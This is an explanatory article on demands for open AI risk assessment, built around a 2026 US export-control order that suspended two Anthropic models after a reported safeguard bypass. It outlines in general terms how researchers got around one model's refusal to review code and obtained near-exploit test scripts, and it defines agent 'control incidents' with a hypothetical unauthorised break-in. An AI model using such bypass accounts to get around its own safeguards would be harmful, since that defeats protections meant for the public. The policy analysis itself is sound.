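# Demands for open, scientific and transparent AI risk assessment and incident response

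## What critics ask for, and who assesses AI risk

AI risk assessment estimates how likely an artificial intelligence model is to cause serious harm, and how bad that harm would be. Developers and governments use these assessments to decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a model. In 2026, advocacy groups, researchers and security professionals, mostly in the United States, objected that too much of this work happens out of public view. They want decision-makers to publish the rules they apply, base decisions on evidence that meets scientific standards, and let independent experts check that evidence. They also want a way to contest secrecy, emergency orders and the findings of incident investigations.

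The decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the US company Anthropic offered in June 2026. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give the model a program with a hidden security flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it.

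A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as training that makes it refuse to explain how to produce a nerve agent. A way around a safeguard is called a bypass, or in the press a "jailbreak". Bypasses are common, and *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement by AI Village, treats them as a basic limitation of language models rather than a defect in one company's models. AI Village is a community of security researchers that has held events for attacking AI models at the hacker conference DEF CON.

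A risk assessment combines these pieces. Suppose a developer finds that its model can write working attack code. The developer still has to estimate how often its filter stops requests for such code and how much uplift the model provides, meaning the extra ability to do harm that a person gains beyond what other available tools already offer. If the filter stops nearly everything and free tools find the same flaws, the developer may conclude that the risk is low enough for release. Two honest assessors could disagree about the same test results because one expects more skilled attackers.

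### Who assesses the risk

A model's developer is the first to assess it and usually runs most of the tests. In a May 2026 letter to President Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) described American oversight as voluntary and developer-led.

The US government's main AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, since federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cyber,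 biological and chemical dangers. The same center is also industry's main contact in government and defends American developers' interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI reported on May 5, 2026 that it had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Tests of these versions measure what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing its safeguards, which may be far more than an ordinary user gets.

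The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, handles the classified side of AI risk assessment under Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs several departments to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy.

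The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in that process, through NIST. But it also administers export controls, which it used on June 12 to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the June order). It is the only American body named here that has taken a frontier model off the market.

In Britain the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. NIST's website lists joint work by the British and American institutes, including a test of a model before its release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can demand documents from developers and fine them. Non-profit evaluators, such as METR in California, also test models and review developers' risk assessments, but they have no legal powers and depend on the access that developers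 grant them.

### One assessment from start to finish

Imagine an American developer that has trained a new frontier model and plans to release it in early 2027.

Before anyone tests the model, there should be written criteria for which results lead to which decision. The developer, like the other large laboratories, has published its safety framework. But the NSA's threshold rests on a classified benchmark, and the White House shares its voluntary framework for reviewing models only with participating companies, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot follow the government's part of the process even at its first step. Critics ask officials to publish the criteria before applying them.

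The developer then tests the model itself, and under the executive order it can also give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. Outsiders may later see a score with little explanation of how the testers obtained it, or no results at all. In its May announcement, CAISI did not name any of the models in its 40-odd evaluations. Outsiders can learn more about downloadable Chinese models, because CAISI publishes assessments of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models by name.

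At this step, critics want testers to describe their methods fully enough for other scientists to criticise and repeat the work. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". It has since opened a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment until February 22, 2027.

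Judging risk from a test score requires deciding how far a laboratory result carries over to real attackers and whether the safeguards will hold, which leaves a lot of room for discretion. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. Developers publish some of their reasoning. Agencies working under the executive order share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the public has no claim to them. Critics want experts who work for neither the developer nor the agency to see the underlying evidence and review the judgement.

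Developers normally decide whether to release a model. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The June order showed that the government can act against a model by other legal means. When it does, the public may see the result but not the reasons. The critics demand notice, written reasons and an appeal.

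After the decision, the developer publishes a report on the model, usually with some passages removed. Khan examined how this would work under a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The developer would write both its own safety framework and the report, and would choose the redactions. An annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. The proposal indicates how much control a leading developer hopes to keep. Critics ask for someone other than the developer to make the final decision on redactions. Khan would have the developer file an unredacted version with a regulator and an adjudicator rule on disputed passages.

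Suppose the released model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and breaks into a computer system it had no permission to enter. This would be an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside the limits set for it. Federal advice on such events dates from October 2026, when NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The agencies advise companies to preserve evidence, stop the activity, strengthen containment before resuming, and then inform the affected parties, the government and the public.

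All ten of the agencies' practices are voluntary, so a company can follow the technical advice and skip the last part. The agencies also define a "control incident" narrowly, as one in which the agent took significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker had directed. If a criminal bypasses the safeguards and orders a break-in, it does not count as a control incident, however much damage it does. Critics ask developers to report serious incidents of both kinds, and investigators independent of the developer to publish their findings.

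### Three kinds of secrecy

Outsiders lose sight of an assessment for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so reading it requires a security clearance and leaking it can be a crime. A request to publish it is unlikely to succeed. Critics can more realistically ask for an unclassified summary, or for reviewers who hold clearances and do not answer to the agency whose work they are checking.

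Commercially confidential material is information that would harm the company that owns it if competitors saw it. A developer that hands over an unreleased model wants to protect its trade secrets, and the executive order provides for nondisclosure terms and intellectual-property protection. The company can waive this confidentiality whenever it likes. The difficulty is that the label can cover too much. Khan considers the grounds for redaction in OpenAI's proposal (security, trade secrets and proprietary information) "broad enough to absorb almost anything".

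Other documents are unpublished because their owner has chosen not to release them, without giving a legal ground. The voluntary framework appears to be one of these, at least in part. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and White House staff went through the framework with companies in August. Outsiders can request such documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires an agency to cite a specific exemption if it refuses. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to enforce such a request, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

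A single report can contain intelligence about a foreign hacking group, a description of a developer's filter, and pages that nobody has a particular reason to hide. Some sound reasons for withholding information involve neither classification nor trade secrets. Publishing a working bypass would help other attackers, and a developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them. In a September 9, 2026 letter to President Trump, led by ARI (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 organisations accepted that the government may withhold portions of its framework for confidentiality or national security, but insisted that it disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". This demand is much narrower than full openness and harder to refuse on security grounds.

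### Who makes the demands

The September signatories seldom agree on regulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology works on civil liberties online. Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America advocate for consumers, and the Alliance for Secure AI campaigns on AI safety. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute are free-market groups that generally want less government. An association of voice actors also signed.

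The letter's signatories argue that if only the largest companies know the rules, those companies gain an advantage over small laboratories and over open-source ones, which let anyone download their models. Gold reported that the administration had generally left these laboratories out of its discussions. The signatories add that Congress cannot legislate sensibly without seeing the framework, and that a confidential process will reduce public trust in the government. Some legislators go further, including Representative Lori Trahan, who argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

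Security professionals and academics became prominent through the June open letter, which asked the government to lift the June order. More than 30 people signed the letter, including academics from Johns Hopkins University and representatives of Adobe, NVIDIA and Zoom, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). The company representatives know the technology well, but their employers have a commercial interest in its availability, since NVIDIA sells the chips that AI models run on and Adobe and Zoom build AI into their products. They belong to "civil society" only in a broad sense, because the term usually refers to groups outside both government and business.

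Critics agree on openness but disagree widely about how much regulation there should be. AI Village, which helped draft the June open letter, accepts that states may regulate AI companies, but it thought this restriction did more harm than good and wanted experts to have a say beforehand. In May, ARI had asked for firmer oversight than voluntary measures. In Britain, rights groups and academics want considerably more. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated December 1, calls for binding duties on everyone involved in making and using AI, a ban on uses incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator with real resources.

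The British signatories also write about different harms, namely discrimination in housing and welfare and the use of AI in decisions on people seeking refuge. The American executive order focuses on cyber capabilities. OpenAI's proposal defines safety by catastrophic risks, and Khan notes that it leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. If the White House published its framework, the September coalition would get most of what it asked for, but the British groups would still have no assessment of the harms they write about.

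## The June 2026 order against two AI models, and the open letter against it

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, which lets defenders use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic had trained it to refuse dangerous requests and had added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block anything suspect. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a bypass that got slightly past them would not reach anything dangerous.

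People close to Anthropic say the government knew about the release. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes one source who said the company had told officials the date several times and heard no objection. Another told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 with Anthropic and approved it, in a report Dawn carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

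*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which shut its models out of military work. There was also trouble over Glasswing. After the administration approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

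### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon runs Anthropic's models on its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. In the days after the release, Amazon's researchers found a bypass in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other laboratories. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

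Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick cited export-control law to require a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, because export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,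 so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Press accounts at the time said officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can build. Fortune (2026) later reported a looser condition, that the government would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed its security concerns. Officials did not say publicly how they would judge whether Anthropic had done so.

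Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and let a list of named organisations use it without a licence, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Reddie (2026). Although Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than the other model, officials could vet a list of companies and agencies, which they could not do with the public.

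On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion means that the technology reaches people the government wants to keep it from. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in its headline.

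Lutnick and Anthropic each gave their own version of the terms on June 30, Lutnick in a letter that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW summarised, and Anthropic in a statement.

| Subject | Lutnick's version | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Anthropic will proactively detect and address them | A new classifier blocks the reported bypass; Anthropic will investigate significant new ones quickly and let the government test the repairs |
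| Future models | Anthropic will work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" | Government partners will get expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards before broad release |
| Misuse | Anthropic will report malicious activity | Anthropic will report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them |
| Other commitments | None listed | Staff and computing power for joint research; work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry |
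| Return of the controls | Commerce may reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments | No mention |

Lutnick's and Anthropic's versions overlap a good deal, but Lutnick's is more demanding. It covers the release of future models, in wording that could mean anything from advance notice to a veto, and he kept the power to restore the controls. Anthropic wrote about testing and cooperation. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2026) concludes that companies are still nominally free to release models but must in practice satisfy "standards devised in secret".

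The technical change was modest. Anthropic said that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so if officials wanted a safeguard that nobody could bypass, they accepted much less. Poireault (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

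### What the officials feared

Lutnick's letter gave few reasons for the restrictions. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that he gave no basis for considering them necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that he warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick said whom he was worried about but gave no evidence that they had access to the models or were about to get it.

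David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In a post on June 13, he wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and according to Sacks, "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). Sacks added that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly describe a bypass that unlocked it as minor.

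That complaint about consistency is fair. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of what it could do, and on June 10 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, with Mythos as the main example, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. But Sacks's argument only works if the bypass unlocked Mythos's special abilities. Administration officials said it did. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything.

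Krikorian compared Sacks's account with Anthropic's in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* and concluded that "both cannot be true, and nothing public lets us tell which is". Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to Mythos. The two sides may have meant different things by "refused". Anthropic argued in those calls that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same, and an official who wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon might well have taken that as a refusal.

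The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A person familiar with the matter gave Semafor this account, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass. The suspicion would help explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, since a hole in Fable 5's safeguards is not an obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted users. It would also fit the NSA's reported push for controls before Fable 5's public release. All of this rests on anonymous sources, but if it is right, much of the later argument over Amazon's findings concerned only part of the government's case.

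### What the Amazon paper contained

Amazon says it does not disclose details of its discussions with governments. Outsiders know about its paper only from Anthropic and one reader Anthropic chose.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. In a demonstration the company had seen, the technique found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that its own staff, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours testing without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

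Anthropic's June 30 account added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this on June 12, although it said then that it had reviewed the report it believed to be behind the order. Such code is closer to an attack than a description of the flaw is, so the June 12 account was more reassuring than the June 30 one.

The outside reader was Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris says Anthropic privately shared the paper with her and asked for her opinion, and that she appears to be "the only outside expert who has actually read the paper". By her account, the researchers gave three models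 (Fable 5, Mythos and the older Opus) open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. The researchers got around the refusal and, after several manual steps, obtained scripts that test whether a repair works.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, and in her post she denies that the finding was a bypass. Yet she told TechCrunch that "the method in the paper is a guardrail bypass technique", as quoted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*. Her position makes most sense if she means that the researchers got past a safeguard that was blocking something harmless. Anthropic similarly describes the finding as a borderline case inside its safety margin.

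It is less clear that the result was harmless. A script that tests a fix often has to trigger the original flaw, so it can be nearly the same code as an attacker's first draft of an exploit. Moussouris's test script and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be the same thing, described with different emphasis.

She also predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figures are right, the first prediction was wrong, because the new classifier stops nearly all uses of the technique. But it also causes more false alarms, which supports her second prediction.

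Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the AI security start-up Corridor, assessed the finding by distinguishing a proof of concept, which shows that someone can exploit a particular flaw, from a full exploit chain, which combines several steps into a working attack. Mythos can search a huge program such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, for hours and then write such chains. Fable 5 cannot, Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and Amazon did not claim to have made it do so.

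The main factual dispute is over how much the bypass opened. Officials said that it opened everything Mythos can do, while Anthropic, Moussouris and Stamos said that it gave access to a small and common part of that. Those three supplied more detail than the officials, and one of them had read the paper without working for either side. But Moussouris could vouch only for the material she had seen. Five other companies had also contacted officials, and their reports, if they wrote any, are not public. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also mentions claims by a separate security researcher.

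### The June open letter

Stamos organised the open letter, and AI Village helped draft it. The signatories published it on June 14, two days after the order, and addressed it to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They asked officials to lift the order and make future assessments of AI risk "open, scientific and transparent".

The letter had more than 40 signatories on Sunday evening. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54, Reuters soon counted more than 80, and SC Media counted more than 100 that same week. The 54 were security chiefs at companies, practitioners and vendors. They included Moussouris; Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos; and Sandra McLeod, security chief at Zoom. Other early signatories were Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the code-testing company Veracode; the computer scientist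 Paul Vixie; and Aaron Grattafiori, a security researcher at NVIDIA.

The signatories based their case against the order on two factual claims. The first was that finding flaws in code is a defensive capability, because any AI system that helps people write secure code has to recognise insecure code. They doubted that what the researchers had demonstrated even counted as offensive. The second was that Fable 5 gave attackers no special advantage. They wrote that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 as able to reproduce the results. If both claims are true, the order took a tool from defenders while attackers could still use many other models.

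The signatories did not reject regulation outright. They set four conditions for it, and the June order met none of them very well:

- **Scientific evaluations, developed with input from industry and academia.** The government published no evaluation of Fable 5 to support the order. The known evidence was an unpublished paper by one company, which had a large investment in Anthropic and also sells access to its models.
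- **Democratic rule-making.** American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. Lutnick's restriction took effect on delivery.
- **Transparent and fair enforcement, with time to remediate.** By its own account, Anthropic had 90 minutes. Fairness is harder to judge, because officials left other companies' models alone on the ground that none had passed the bar set by Mythos, and they did not publish a measurement of that bar.
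- **Use only to the minimal extent necessary for the safety of the American public.** Lutnick cut off all foreigners, including allied governments and Anthropic's engineers. A narrower order might have made Anthropic send all security-related requests to an older model for a few weeks, which Fable 5 already did with the requests it blocked.

Stamos expanded on the third condition in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to fly again. Stamos said Anthropic had no idea how to get its model turned back on, because nobody had written down the standard. The comparison is good for procedure but weaker on the science, since aviation regulators have decades of accident data and settled engineering tests, and Stamos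 himself called the available security evaluations "not fantastic".

In the same interview, Stamos said he expected little from regulating the core models, since anyone can download capable Chinese ones. He would start by regulating consumer uses, such as chatbots that encourage suicide and apps that produce fake nude images. He said any cyber rules should be written down, fair, and limited to the ability to produce full working exploit chains. He advised officials to call Anthropic's adjustments to its classifier a victory, lift the order, and then write such rules. The settlement two weeks later looked much like the first two of these steps.

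### How well the letter holds up

The commercial interest extended beyond NVIDIA, Adobe and Zoom. Stamos, Levy and Wysopal have all built careers at companies that sell security products, and those companies benefit from a strong model that finds flaws cheaply. The three could still be right, but officials had reason to want the view of someone with less at stake.

A bigger problem is that the signatories had not seen the evidence. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. She presented this as a sign of how strongly they felt, since they were staking their reputations on the conviction that "whatever the paper says," it could not justify taking the models from defenders. That conviction is not scientific, because no finding could change it. In the same letter, the signatories asked for open, scientific assessment and declared that there was no "real risk" to justify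 the order.

The information the signatories had came largely from Anthropic. AI Village openly based its description of the bypass on the company's public statement. Anthropic was also the first to say that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, two days before the letter appeared. The signatories use these models every day and could reasonably describe their general abilities, but they could not know whether the models matched Amazon's specific findings. The more than 100 signatures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because on this question most of them rely on Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter, and on one person it chose to read the paper. Anthropic could have shown the paper to several experts, including some likely to disagree, although Amazon's wishes or the risk of spreading the technique may have limited its choices.

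The letter's argument is weakest for Mythos 5. The signatories wanted the controls lifted from both models, but the evidence about Amazon's bypass concerns Fable 5. Stamos told Hendrix that Mythos is "almost certainly the best model out there for finding bugs", and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Krikorian cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier version, in three. Ten attempts are too few to tell the two apart, and the test did not include Mythos 5. Krikorian, who opposed the shutdown, accepted that parity with Mythos remained unproven. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that some of the executives who signed had spent April warning about the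 dangers of Mythos.

These objections weaken the procedural demands less. Nobody has to read Amazon's paper to think that a company should learn why the government is shutting down its product. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards".

### The later test, and the order's defenders

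Anthropic eventually tested the claim about other models and said in its June 30 statement that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's paper. It then tried the single exploit demonstration on eight models, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce it. This is better evidence than anything available when the signatories wrote, and it supports their claim that Amazon's results required no special ability.

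Anthropic, which ran the test, also had the most to gain from the result. It did not publish in that statement how it prompted the models, how many attempts they needed or how much help they got. The test also covered only the flaws reported in the paper. Models that do equally well on easy problems may still differ on harder ones, and a skilled attacker using the same bypass might have set Fable 5 harder problems than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders cannot check this without the paper or a new experiment.

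CAISI, the government's testing centre, could have settled more of this. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought this of the original safeguards, the order is harder to defend. But this is Anthropic's summary, and it covers the safeguards' general strength, not whether this bypass gave attackers anything new.

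The people who defended the order publicly were mostly officials, and none of them released technical evidence. Support outside government was more qualified. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless set out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that frontier models are the kind of technology they exist to govern because they have both civilian and military uses. This argument explains why officials might use export controls, but it does not establish that the bypass was dangerous enough to justify them. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and did not sign the letter, thought the government's reaction suggested its worries were real, but considered the abrupt ban the wrong response. Krikorian was also inclined to believe the people who had seen the classified or private briefings on what the models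 could do.

Some of the support probably hurt the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Sacks had insisted that the order had nothing to do with earlier quarrels. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, went further than most critics. In a post on its court brief in the Pentagon dispute, it described the export controls as an escalation of the administration's "war on Anthropic". The administration could dislike Anthropic and still be right about its models, but it had published no reasons, so outsiders had little besides that dislike by which to judge the order.

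The better argument for the officials is that they may have had too little time to meet the signatories' conditions. If they sincerely believed on June 12 that hostile intelligence services could access the abilities of Mythos through a public website, they could not have waited for a peer-reviewed evaluation or public comment, and a long remediation period would have given an attacker just as long to work. The signatories' conditions describe how to make lasting rules and enforce them fairly. The signatories offered no separate procedure for such a case, and did not specify how much evidence should be enough when a government thinks it has only an afternoon to act.

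## Emergency orders: notice, reasons and appeal

Ordinary rule-making takes months, which is too slow if an official believes a model is dangerous now. American export law lets the government act faster by sending a private letter that takes effect immediately. The recipient has few ways to challenge it, and all of them are slow.

### The private letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act mostly through a public list, where exporters look up their product and its destination to find out whether they need a licence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not on the list. A Biden-era rule would have added some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

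BIS can also tell a company in a confidential letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions have often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter was broader, covering everyone in the world who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident.

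Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

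The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to publish a draft rule and take comments, and it lets courts strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. Congress exempted most decisions under the export law from both the comment requirement and this court review. The exemptions have practical reasons, since a public proposal to block a sale would prompt the buyer to hurry, and a letter about one firm's customers may contain trade secrets or intelligence. The export law provides for public comment when officials identify which emerging technologies need control, but officials can impose an interim control by letter.

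The recipient can apply for a licence or ask a senior Commerce official to reconsider. The restriction normally stays in force in the meantime, and an appeal inside the department looks unlikely to succeed when the Secretary has signed the letter. In court, the exemption rules out the usual argument that an agency acted unreasonably. The recipient can still argue that the law did not give Commerce the power it used, or that the order violated the Constitution.

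Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the June order vacated, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It claimed, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case ended without a ruling on whether the order was legal.

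### Whether using a model exports it

Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release," such as giving a foreign engineer in California a controlled design. It is much less clear that Anthropic releases anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer.

The user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, and Congress would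 hardly need the bill if BIS already had that power.

Commerce could answer that a model's outputs reveal more than those of ordinary software. In distillation, a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled person can work back from a compiled program to something like its source code, yet BIS does not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is reasonable, though distillation may be easier on a large scale. Rozenshtein has suggested that particular answers could instead count as controlled technology because they help someone build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such item.

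The military-intelligence ground has a different weakness, because the regulation concerns particular countries and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner everywhere. The firm accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

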